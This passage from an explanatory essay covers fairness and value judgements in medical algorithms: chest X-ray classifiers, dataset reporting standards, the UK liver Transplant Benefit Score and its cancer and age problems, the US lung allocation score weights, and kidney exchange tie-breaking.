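The improvement often disappeared on other data. The researchers tested the models on five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam, and examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair in the other collections, and in three more the relationship was weak. In a separate test, a model trained on Stanford data missed illness about equally often in men and women at Stanford. On the Boston data, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, making it 3.2 points higher for women.

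Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups in its original setting was therefore a poor way to get a fair one elsewhere. On average, it worked better to choose the model whose features contained the least information about patients' groups. But removing such information is not always right. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model that ignored it would be less accurate. In the corrected models, as the gap between groups in missed illness shrank, the gap in calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) tended to grow.

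### Raising the average, raising the worst, or levelling down

Suppose 1,000 people with pneumonia have an X-ray, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. A classifier detects 95% of cases in the large group and 60% in the small group. It finds 855 + 60 = 915 cases, so its maker can truthfully advertise a detection rate of 91.5%. But 40 of the 85 people it misses belong to the small group, which makes up a tenth of the patients.

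The maker could replace it with one of three new versions, all with the same number of false alarms.

| Version | Large group: cases found | Small group: cases found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 |
| A: raise the average | 873 of 900 (97%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 933 |
| B: raise the worst-served group | 846 of 900 (94%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 926 |
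| C: equalise by lowering | 540 of 900 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 600 |

Compared with A, B finds 20 more cases in the small group and 27 fewer in the large one, or seven fewer overall. Somebody who counts every missed case equally should therefore choose A. Choosing B means giving a case in the small group at least 1.35 times (27/20) the weight of a case in the large group. That is a value judgement, which one could defend if doctors have long diagnosed the small group late, or if its members have less chance of a second opinion.

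Version C removes the gap, but it finds 315 fewer people than the current version and helps nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. No hospital would choose C deliberately, but a developer who judged models only by the size of the gap would rank it first. Yang and colleagues warned in 2024 that methods for equalising error rates often have this effect to some degree. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that equalising both missed cases and false alarms can require a developer to deliberately worsen the results for one group, and they doubt that this is ethically desirable.

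A developer can instead set a separate threshold for each group. This can equalise the rate of missed cases, but it causes more false alarms in some groups and requires giving the software each patient's group. Dividing patients by two sexes, five age bands and six racial groups also creates 60 combinations, many with too few patients for a reliable threshold.

Equal performance across groups can be measured in several ways. Suppose 400 of 1,000 older patients are ill and 50 of 1,000 younger ones are, and a classifier misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both groups. It classifies 620 older patients as healthy, of whom 80, or 13%, are ill. It classifies 865 younger patients as healthy, of whom only 10, or about 1%, are ill. A healthy result is therefore much less reliable for an older patient, even though the error rates are equal. When one group is ill more often,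 only a perfect classifier can equalise missed cases, false alarms and the reliability of a healthy result. For software used to decide who sees a doctor first, equal rates of missed illness seem the most important of these, since a missed patient may lose the chance of prompt treatment.

### Describing the data

Hospitals cannot see these choices in an average, so they need to know who was in the data and how well the classifier worked for each group. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A datasheet answers a standard list of questions, including why the dataset was created and what it should not be used for. Healthsheet is a version for medical data.

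The STANDING Together recommendations draw on both but concentrate on bias. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* how an international group led from Birmingham, England, produced them between 2021 and 2023. The group included doctors, computer scientists, regulators, patients and employees of companies such as Google. It reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items, with advice from a committee of 12 patients and members of the public.

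The group then used a Delphi process, in which participants vote anonymously in several rounds and the organisers revise the text in response to their comments. The first online round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and the third, which covered only one late addition, had 71. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% voted to exclude it, and none was. Although more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way, 26 people made the final choice at a two-day meeting in June 2023, where each item needed 70% support. They removed three items and added one, leaving 29.

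Eighteen recommendations are for people who create datasets. These creators should explain in plain language where the data came from, which groups are in it and which are missing, whether because they could not reach a clinic or opted out of sharing their records. They should also say who assigned the labels and whether a label stands in for something else, as cost did for illness in the care-management score. Such details matter for the Boston X-rays because the hospital's data includes race and insurance only for patients who went into intensive care. About 100,000 images therefore lack this information, and any comparison by race leaves out many of the less seriously ill.

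The other 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets to build or test AI. Before testing, they should identify the groups most at risk of harm, then report performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty. They should also look for problems in groups where they did not expect them, and plan how to reduce the remaining risks. They should disclose any attempt to change how performance differs between groups, including the use of separate thresholds. A developer of the pneumonia classifier would therefore have to publish the 60% as well as the 91.5%, and say if it had chosen version B over version A.

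The recommendations do not specify whether 60% is acceptable or which version is right. They also do not list groups that everyone must check, because caste may matter in one country and race in another. Anyone who cannot meet a recommendation should explain why. This flexibility makes the recommendations usable in many countries, but a developer could follow all 29 and still sell a classifier that works badly for some patients, as long as it disclosed the poor performance.

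### Auditing the classifier

Even good documentation cannot replace testing, as the models trained on the medical text collection HC4 showed. In 2022, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published a procedure for such testing, called the medical algorithmic audit. Auditors consider what errors a system could make in a particular clinic, what might cause them and how they could harm patients. They then look for those errors, partly by testing the system separately on different patient groups. *Beyond ideals* explains that the auditor may be the developer or a user, such as a doctor, and that the report should cover the datasets, the test results, plans to reduce risk and any changes made afterwards.

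A Boston hospital could have found the 3.2-point gap by auditing the Stanford classifier before relying on it. The hospital would have had to do so on its own initiative because, according to Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper, the FDA did not require developers to test their products on outside data.

Classifiers are hard to audit for small groups of patients. If a classifier misses 20% of the sick patients in some group, a test on 37 of those patients could easily give a miss rate anywhere from 7% to 33%. A hospital with few such patients would have to pool its results with other hospitals or wait years for a reliable estimate. *Machine Learning for Health* notes that auditors also often lack basic facts about the data, such as which type of machine produced an image, and so cannot check whether the model still works with images from a different type.

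Few dataset makers report even basic demographic details. *Evaluating Diversity in Open Photoplethysmography Datasets* cites a count of physiological datasets on PhysioNet, a public research archive, in which under 7% included age, sex, race and ethnicity. No comparable count exists yet for the full STANDING Together list. Regulators in the UK and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, but Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, write that adoption still needs work and that developers lack practical tools for applying them. Following them in full also costs money that small research teams may not have.

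Studies often omit patient demographics even for products already on sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 192 datasets used to test commercial eye-imaging AI sold in Europe, Australia and the United States. The studies reported patients' age for 52% of the datasets, sex for 51% and ethnicity for only 21%, so a doctor reading them could not find out which ethnic groups the other 152 datasets included.

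## The UK liver score: maximising survival over five years

A donated liver can usually go to only one patient, unlike an X-ray classifier, which can be used for any number. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, began using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to choose between patients. For each liver, the formula predicts how long every suitable patient would live over the next five years with that liver and without a transplant. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the largest difference between the two predictions, then to the patient with the next largest if the first one's doctors decline it.

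Before 2018, NHSBT offered livers to transplant centres by region, and doctors there mostly chose the patient in greatest need. A working group began comparing alternatives in 2013. In a 2025 guide for patients, the British Liver Trust, a charity, describes the three goals under consideration. Allocation by need favours the patient likely to die soonest, allocation by utility favours the patient who would live longest after the operation, and allocation by benefit favours the patient who would gain the most time from the transplant.

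According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients join the list. Measuring survival from that day is a value judgement. A service that measured it only from the operation could improve its figures by letting the sickest patients die waiting. In November 2014 the group recommended allocating livers by benefit.

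The score is not used for every liver. Patients with sudden liver failure come first, and children have separate arrangements. Local doctors choose who gets livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, which make up about half of the total. A liver that reaches the main adult list also has a 10% chance of being reserved for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can ruin a patient's life but are not soon fatal. The computer ranks those patients by waiting time.

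### Five years or a lifetime

The original score used 21 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes. The result is a number of days:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the same five years without a transplant.

Suppose blood tests show equally severe liver disease in a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old. With a transplant, the formula predicts that the younger patient will live 1,570 of the next 1,826 days and the older one 1,600. Without a transplant, it predicts 860 days for the younger patient and 260 for the older one. These invented figures are close to the formula's typical predictions for the two age groups.

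30-year-old: 1,570 − 860 = 710

62-year-old: 1,600 − 260 = 1,340

The 62-year-old scores almost twice as high and gets the liver. But the formula counts only survival in the first five years, and most transplant patients live longer than that. To see what this leaves out, suppose doctors knew that the 30-year-old would live 30 years with the liver and 2.5 years without it, and that the 62-year-old would live 14 years with it and nine months without it.

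| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 62-year-old | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 | 62-year-old |
| 10 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 | 62-year-old |
| 20 | 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 | 14 − 0.75 = 13.25 | 30-year-old |
| Whole life | 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 | 14 − 0.75 = 13.25 | 30-year-old |

The two patients' order changes only when the limit passes 15.75 years. As long as both would outlive the limit with a new liver, they get equal credit for life after the transplant, so their ranking depends only on how long they could survive without one. With uncertain forecasts the change would be more gradual, but extending the limit by a few years might still do little for many young patients.

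There is a good argument for putting the 62-year-old first anyway. Without a transplant she will die in nine months, and if another suitable liver arrives within two and a half years, both patients can live. The score does not directly account for this possibility, because it compares a transplant now with no transplant. But the argument depends on the 30-year-old getting a later liver, and older, sicker patients keep joining the list ahead of him.

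Waiting for a transplant also harms patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, a patient who waited more than three years describes becoming too ill to work by the second year. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The groups ask NHSBT to count quality of life on the waiting list, which the score leaves out.

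*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the developers' explanation that they chose five years because data for that length of follow-up "were readily available", while data for longer follow-up were not. It also quotes a patient group that objected through official channels in 2015, three years before the launch. The group warned that the limit would underestimate what younger patients gain and that long waits would damage their chances of a career and family, but NHSBT kept the limit.

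### Learning from people who left the list

Predicting survival without a transplant is difficult because most people on a transplant list eventually get one. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on the statistical methods, the first waiting-list model used 4,827 adult registrations from 2006 to 2012. A separate model of survival after a transplant used 3,484 transplants from the same years.

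In those years centres generally gave livers to patients in the greatest need, so the sickest people tended to leave the waiting-list data shortly before they might have died. A model that ignored this would overestimate survival on the waiting list. The statisticians corrected for it by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. If eight of ten very ill patients received transplants, for example, each of the remaining two would count five times. If one of those two died, the model would estimate a 50% death rate for all ten, based on only two people. The actual correction left wide margins of error, and it could not account for anything that doctors had noticed but not recorded.

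Few patients were still waiting after two years, so the later part of each five-year forecast was based on little data. The forecasts also varied greatly with the year the model assumed a patient had joined the list. The first version treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. A patient joining in 2018 therefore got a forecast based on care from a decade earlier.

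### Why cancer seemed to lengthen life

NHSBT used separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues compared the two models in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet*. They simulated patients with chronic liver disease, calculated their scores, then added cancer and recalculated the scores.

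Having cancer made a patient less likely to receive an offer, because the formula predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients who did not have cancer. A typical small tumour roughly doubled this predicted survival, and even a large one increased it by about half.

The way patients were selected for the list could explain this absurd result. Doctors often put cancer patients on the list because of the tumour, while the liver still works fairly well. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails. In the original data, its typical level was 21 micromoles per litre in cancer patients and 57 in other patients. When they joined the list, 4% of the cancer patients were in hospital, compared with 17% of the others.

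The cancer model was therefore based mainly on people with fairly stable livers. It took blood tests into account, but it had complete records for only 660 patients, 27 of them in hospital, so there was little evidence of what happens when someone has both a tumour and a failing liver. Adding a tumour to a very ill simulated patient switched the calculation from a model based largely on failing livers to one based largely on working ones. The different starting years may have widened the gap.

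Narayanan and colleagues compare this with an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so relying on that pattern to decide who needs treatment could be dangerous.

The mistake probably affected patients. Attia and colleagues report that the score rarely directed livers to people with cancer in its first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic. These patients were 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how many patients would have lived under another formula.

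According to a commenter on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, other specialists defended the score in *The Lancet* by arguing that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify giving some of them lower priority, but not predicting that the same patient would live longer with a tumour than without one.

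The test was an outside audit by simulation, much like the tests of language models that changed only the patient's background. The auditors didn't need confidential records, but they did need a formula they could run, and NHSBT's published methods made that possible.

### Equally ill, but younger

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh used a similar approach to study age. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended the Scottish transplant unit since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the UK list. The researchers added representative synthetic data, calculated scores and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

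The two groups were equally ill by UKELD, the blood-test score that UK doctors used to judge need before 2018. Yet the median benefit score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. The formula predicted that older patients would survive 263 days without a transplant and younger ones 861. With a transplant, the predictions were 1,599 and 1,573 days, a difference of less than four weeks.

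Nearly all of the gap in scores therefore came from predictions about the waiting list. The score was meant to balance need against survival after surgery, but it mostly measures need because almost everyone does well for five years with a new liver. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The allocation systems in the United States and in the Eurotransplant group of European countries did not favour older patients in this way.

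The study shows how the formula treats people of different ages, but not whether its predictions are wrong. An older person may well die sooner than a younger one with the same blood results. Selection could also have exaggerated the difference, because if doctors before 2013 quickly gave livers to young patients who looked especially ill, the young people left in the data would have been unusually resilient.

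Waiting times changed in the direction expected from the study. According to BBC figures reported by TechInformed, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. After the score was introduced, the gap grew to more than 200 days.

### Lives saved

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), the scheme's own evaluation, sets out the case for it. Before the launch, the researchers simulated offers under rules based on need, utility and benefit, using patients whose records they had not used to build the models. Judged by deaths on the waiting list and years of life, offering by benefit performed best.

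After the launch, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients survived longer from the day they joined it. Survival after surgery did not get worse. In the first two years, the score directed 68% of livers donated after brain death to adults and larger children on the non-emergency list.

This is good evidence that patients did better under the new scheme, but weaker evidence that the formula was the reason. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) switched from regional to national offering at the same time, which would have helped very ill patients in regions with few donors under almost any sensible rule. The improvement also did not last in every later year. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the waiting list, depending on the year, compared with 10%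 to 11% before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted part of this period.

A larger share of livers also went to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list evened out across ages. People who think everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying can call this fairer than the old system, but those who give more weight to years of life lost, or who think someone who has lived only 30 years has a stronger claim, will disagree. Equal death rates can still mean a large loss of future life among the young, and the scheme's success measures could not be used to decide which matters more.

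### Corrections without an appeal

NHSBT noticed the cancer problem before the *Lancet* letter. Its monitoring committee had raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients received, and in November 2019 its Liver Advisory Group, which makes allocation policy, agreed to set up a group to consider updating the formula. That group ran 14 simulations and described its methods in November 2021. NHSBT began using new estimates on 4 October 2022, five months before the letter appeared.

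The new waiting-list data covered 8,393 registrations up to 2016. The statisticians dropped factors that made no statistically significant difference and assigned new patients to the most recent group of years. Because they still had data on few long waits, they estimated the survival curve partly from other registries. The current policy lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the changes had helped people with cancer.

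In May 2023, NHSBT made another correction after discussions in its committees. It set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the model for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant. It is reasonable for a committee to have this power, since being in hospital can depend on local practice as well as on illness. But the public list of 16 factors still includes "inpatient status", so a patient reading it could not tell that the factor no longer counts for most people on the waiting list.

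In September 2019, a software update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver. NHSBT removed the change after eight days and reported it in later reviews.

These corrections did not give individual patients a way to object. Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose story the *Financial Times* published in November 2023. She found out about the score by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked for explanations, officials repeatedly told her she would not understand. She eventually saw how her age affected her score by using an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the *Lancet* letter, and his team.

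Her doctors could not override the result, and she had nowhere to appeal. The National Appeals Panel, which has existed since 2011, only decides whether patients who fall outside the usual criteria may join the list. Doctors submit the cases, and representatives of the transplant centres vote on them. The panel approved 128 of 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, so it often helped people who had been shut out of the list. But approval does not raise a patient's priority, so the panel could not help someone already on the list.

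Some doctors make up for a patient's low score by using livers that centres allocate locally. PSC Support, in its response to the draft review of the scheme, calls these livers "a lifeline" for some of its patients. But they come from donors whose hearts had stopped, and carry about twice the risk of failure. A young patient may therefore have to choose between a riskier liver now and an uncertain wait.

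### Why publication was not enough

The method was public, and NHSBT published regular monitoring reports. Attia and colleagues took their figures on cancer patients from one of them, the *Thirty-Six Month Review* of 2021. The problems still took years to become widely known, for different reasons in each case.

The formula used separate models for patients with and without cancer, so no single weight showed that it treated cancer as lengthening life. The error appeared only when someone put the same patient through both models. A public calculator and a few dozen test patients would probably have exposed it before the launch. Once the monitoring committee saw the effect on offers, most of the remaining delay came from repairing the formula.

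The effect of the five-year limit was easier to foresee, and the patient group had foreseen it in 2015. But the monitoring reports, much like the formula, measured deaths on the list and survival over fairly short periods, so they left out the decades of life that a young patient might have gained. Because the reports checked the formula against its own target, they could show that it worked as designed but not that the target was wrong.

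Public explanations also gave more attention to the formula's inputs than to its target. Narayanan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong emphasis, and the care-management score that predicted cost is an earlier example of why the target matters. Someone who learns that the liver formula considers age may assume that it favours the young, who have most of their lives ahead of them. Knowing that it counts only five years of survival would let them work out that it probably does not.

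### The case against prediction

Narayanan and colleagues use the liver score as an example in a broader argument against making decisions about people by predicting their futures. One of their objections is that developers rarely have data on the outcome they care about, so they predict something available instead. The liver score's developers wanted to predict years of life gained, but predicted days gained out of five years.

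Another objection is that prediction favours utilitarian ethics, which aims for the greatest total good, because totals are easy to calculate. Many people feel that a patient born with liver disease has a stronger claim than one who drank heavily, and donors may want to help somebody nearby. A committee would struggle to agree on numbers for such views, so it may leave them out and treat the remaining calculation as neutral. Narayanan and colleagues do not reject the utilitarian approach outright, but want the public to decide on it democratically.

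This is a fair criticism of how NHSBT chose the five-year limit, though a committee that uses software need not be utilitarian. NHSBT's rules already give children separate access and reserve some livers for patients with variant syndromes, allocating them partly by waiting time. Its committees could have protected young adults similarly. They could also have asked the public to set the weights, as the organisers of some lung and kidney schemes have done.

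The argument also does not show that NHSBT should return the choice to individual doctors. Narayanan and colleagues accept that someone must compare hundreds of patients quickly, and that the scheme appears to save more lives than its predecessor. The old UKELD rule was also a statistical formula, as a commenter on their essay points out. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, adjusting the formula to achieve an acceptable spread of ages, or, as their least preferred option, removing age from it. If older patients do die sooner than younger patients with the same UKELD score, removing age would save some younger people but lead to more deaths among older people.

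NHSBT replies, according to agediscrimination.info, that it has to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible. About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver at any time, and any rule will leave some of them without one. This is a strong reply to critics who object to ranking patients at all, but a weaker one to Meredith, who could accept that somebody must wait and still ask why the calculation left out everything after her thirty-sixth birthday.

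### A planned return to need

NHSBT began a formal review of the scheme and surveyed patients and the public in 2025. According to PSC Support, the draft recommended a score based on need that includes quality of life and does not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a way to appeal against a patient's priority, a tool people could use to calculate scores, and extra points for patients with certain diagnoses.

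Basing the score on need would be a fairly small change, since the present formula already measures little besides need. The larger changes would be to the role of age and the value placed on suffering. Quality of life is hard to compare between diseases, and the review acknowledged that doctors lack validated tools to do so. Giving extra priority to people whose illness makes life miserable would also differ from the usual practice of counting healthier years as worth more, a practice that can disadvantage disabled people.

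The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe, one of the best-known critics of the scheme being replaced, had served on the group that re-estimated the score and had co-written the *Lancet* letter. But *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the benefit score as the method in use. In autumn 2025, PSC Support had complained that some adjustments NHSBT had agreed to were still not in place after more than five years.

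## Lungs and kidneys: asking patients and the public to set the weights

NHSBT's committees set the liver score's five-year limit themselves and kept it when patients objected. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for sharing organs, asked patients, clinicians and others how much each goal should count before it designed a new lung score. That score came into force on 9 March 2023.

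The old lung allocation rules sorted patients into classes, partly by whether they were within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A patient 249 miles away could be offered lungs before a much sicker one at 251. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Miller and Alcorn (2021) gave OPTN's board a plan to replace the classes with a single score out of 100.

### Adding up the points

The computer rates each patient from 0 to 100 on several factors, multiplies each rating by the factor's weight and adds the results. The urgency rating depends on how much of the next year the patient would probably live without a transplant, and each day affects the rating more when the patient is expected to have fewer days left. The survival rating depends on how much of the five years after surgery the patient would probably live, with every day counting equally.

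Biological disadvantage covers three things that make a suitable donor hard to find: blood type, antibodies against many donors' tissue, and height, because short people need small lungs. Access gives 20 points to patients under 18 and 5 to people who donated an organ while alive. Travel favours patients close to the donor.

In this invented example, Rosa, who is short and has a blood type that is hard to match, and Tom, who lives near the donor, both need the same lungs.

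| Factor | Weight | Rosa's rating | Rosa's points | Tom's rating | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25% | 60 | 15 | 56 | 14 |
| Survival | 25% | 60 | 15 | 64 | 16 |
| Biological disadvantage | 15% | 40 | 6 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Access | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | 10% | 60 | 6 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 42 | | 41 |

Rosa gets the first offer by one point. With margins this small, the choice of weights can matter as much as the patients' medical facts.

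### Turning comparisons into weights

OPTN collected opinions with the analytic hierarchy process. Respondents see two goals at a time, pick the more important one and rate the difference in importance from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The method treats each rating as a ratio, so a 3 means that one goal is three times as important as the other.

Suppose a respondent rates urgency as twice as important as survival, survival as three times as important as travel, and urgency as four times as important as travel. These answers do not quite fit together, since the first two imply that urgency is six times as important as travel. A common way to find a compromise is to multiply each goal's three ratios, counting 1 for the goal against itself, and take the cube root:

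Urgency: ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2.00

Survival: ∛(1/2 × 1 × 3) = 1.14

Travel: ∛(1/4 × 1/3 × 1) = 0.44

The total is 3.58. Dividing each figure by it gives weights of 56% for urgency, 32% for survival and 12% for travel.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on people intending the ratios that their ratings imply. A rating of 5 is labelled "strong", and someone who strongly prefers one goal to another may not realise that choosing this rating gives the preferred goal five times the weight of the other.

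### What people asked for and what they got

Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that 196 people took part. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of them, and patients, a category made up mostly of transplant recipients and their relatives, made up 31%. Respondents took an average of eight minutes to make 16 comparisons, about 30 seconds each. Alcorn warned the lung committee, the specialists and patient representatives designing the score, that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

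The table compares the respondents' weights with those in the old rules and the two versions of the score. Six groups, such as patients and hospital staff, count equally in the respondents' figures. These figures add up to 98% as published.

| Factor | Old rules (estimated) | Respondents, 2020 | Score from March 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
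| Survival | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biological disadvantage | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age under 18 | 4% (favouring adults) | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past living donor | none | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Travel | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The old rules had no explicit weights, so Stewart, Wood and colleagues inferred them in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (2021) from how the computer had ranked patients for adult donors' lungs. The 81% for travel comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over realistic distances, travel still mattered most, but by much less. A weight's meaning is clear only alongside its rating scale, and respondents who compared goals by name could hardly have known how many points a patient would lose for an extra hundred miles.

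The committee treated the answers as a starting point. It cut the weight for past living donors because they very rarely need a lung, and a larger weight would have taken points from other goals. The lower weight seems to have done them no harm. According to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, fewer than ten past donors joined the list after the change, and all of them received transplants.

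The committee relied on simulations to set other weights. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that let users choose the outcomes they wanted, such as fewer deaths or a limit on travel, and then calculated suitable weights. In the simulations, reducing the travel weight below 10% sent lungs farther without saving many more people, while raising it above 10% quickly increased deaths on the waiting list. The committee chose 10%, which respondents had also asked for.

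Balancing urgency against survival was harder. In the simulation, the old rules led to 435 waiting-list deaths. Equal weights for urgency and survival reduced this to 260, and giving urgency twice the weight of survival reduced it to 231. The committee still chose equal weights, because they gave the best combined survival before and after surgery and because most respondents considered urgency and survival equally important.

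Respondents' written comments also changed what the score measured. The exercise had asked about surviving one year after a transplant, and some people wrote that a year was too short. The committee switched to five years after an analysis found that five-year survival could be predicted about as reliably as one-year survival.

Miller and Alcorn told the board in their briefing that respondents wanted urgency and survival each to make up about a quarter of the score, but Alcorn's earlier table gives 18% and 19%. The higher figures may come from a different way of averaging the answers. Still, a board member who read only the briefing would have thought the proposal was closer to the respondents' wishes than it was.

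### After the launch

OPTN (2024) compared the first year of the new score with the year before. Transplants rose 16%, from 281 to 327 for every 100 years that patients collectively spent waiting. Deaths and removals for being too sick fell 29%, from 24 to 17. Survival six months after surgery stayed the same. The number of lung transplants was already growing, so these changes cannot all be due to the score, but the fall in deaths is large and in the direction the simulations predicted.

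The simulations behind the policy also contained an error. Lyden (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, explains that after researchers discovered it, OPTN changed the score in September 2023 to give patients with blood type O better access. Their transplant rate then rose. Asking more people about their values would not have caught this error, because respondents could say how much a difficult blood type should count but depended on the modellers to work out what a given number of points would do.

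### The board overrules its committee

Organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, sometimes skip patients at the top of the list, often to place an organ before it deteriorates. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, found that this had become more common since the lung score began. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. The score tends to put patients from many distant hospitals near the top of the list, and contacting all those hospitals takes time.

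In November 2025 the lung committee considered giving travel more weight. OPTN (2025) records that 12 members voted to keep the score unchanged and monitor it. Skipping was already declining, and simulations suggested that more weight on travel would slightly reduce transplants for children and the shortest patients, who are disproportionately women. Nine members named a 15% weight for travel, with a new distance scale, as the least bad option if the board insisted on a change.

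OPTN (2025) reports that three days later the board did insist, voting 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency measure and to shrink every other weight in proportion. If the ratings in the example stayed the same, Rosa's total would become 43 and Tom's 44, so Tom would get the lungs.

The change took effect in May 2026, before the public had a chance to comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, argued in *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that it would increase deaths among people who are hard to match. The evidence for that is weak, since the simulated rise in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that the change will stop organisations from skipping patients is also weak. The new weights lapse after a year unless the board adopts them permanently. In June 2026, HRSA was still developing the organ-by-organ figures that would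 help the board judge the weights, according to OPTN (2026).

OPTN had planned to introduce similar scores for other organs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told OPTN to pause that work until it had dealt with the skipping problem. By mid-2026, HRSA expected broader policy development to resume only after it awarded a new contract to support the committees.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

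The lung exercise asked people to compare abstract goals. Researchers can also infer the weights by asking people to choose between patients, as Freedman and colleagues did in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If Ann's husband can donate to Bob, and Bob's sister can donate to Ann, both patients get a transplant. Software searches a pool of such pairs for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several combinations often tie, and standard software chooses among them without using any moral criterion.

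Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online volunteers which facts about a patient should count. Age, health-related behaviour and general health came up most often. The researchers turned these into eight profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Another 289 volunteers then chose which patient should get a kidney in every pair of profiles.

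The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile a score so that

probability of choosing A over B = score of A / (score of A + score of B).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same person with a history of skin cancer scored 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the patient without cancer 81% of the time (1 / 1.24). The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had a history of cancer scored 0.003.

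In simulations, the software used the scores only to choose between combinations with equal numbers of transplants, so favouring higher-scoring patients never reduced the total. Patients with high-scoring profiles received kidneys more often than under the standard software, and those with low-scoring profiles less often. The effect was greatest for pairs with blood types that are hard to match, such as a type O patient with a type A donor, because many of them never find a swap.

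The exact scores made little difference as long as the order of the profiles stayed the same. Designers therefore need not worry much about precision, but the software can disregard minority preferences. By the model's estimate, about 60% of choices favoured a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day over a 70-year-old who had one a month, when both were otherwise healthy. In a simple tie between those two patients, the software would choose the younger one every time, so the 40% of choices that went the other way would have no effect.

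### Consent and fair process

People who may need an organ or donate one have a better claim to set the weights than a programmer does. There is also a practical reason to ask them. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out that rules the public rejects could make people less willing to donate.

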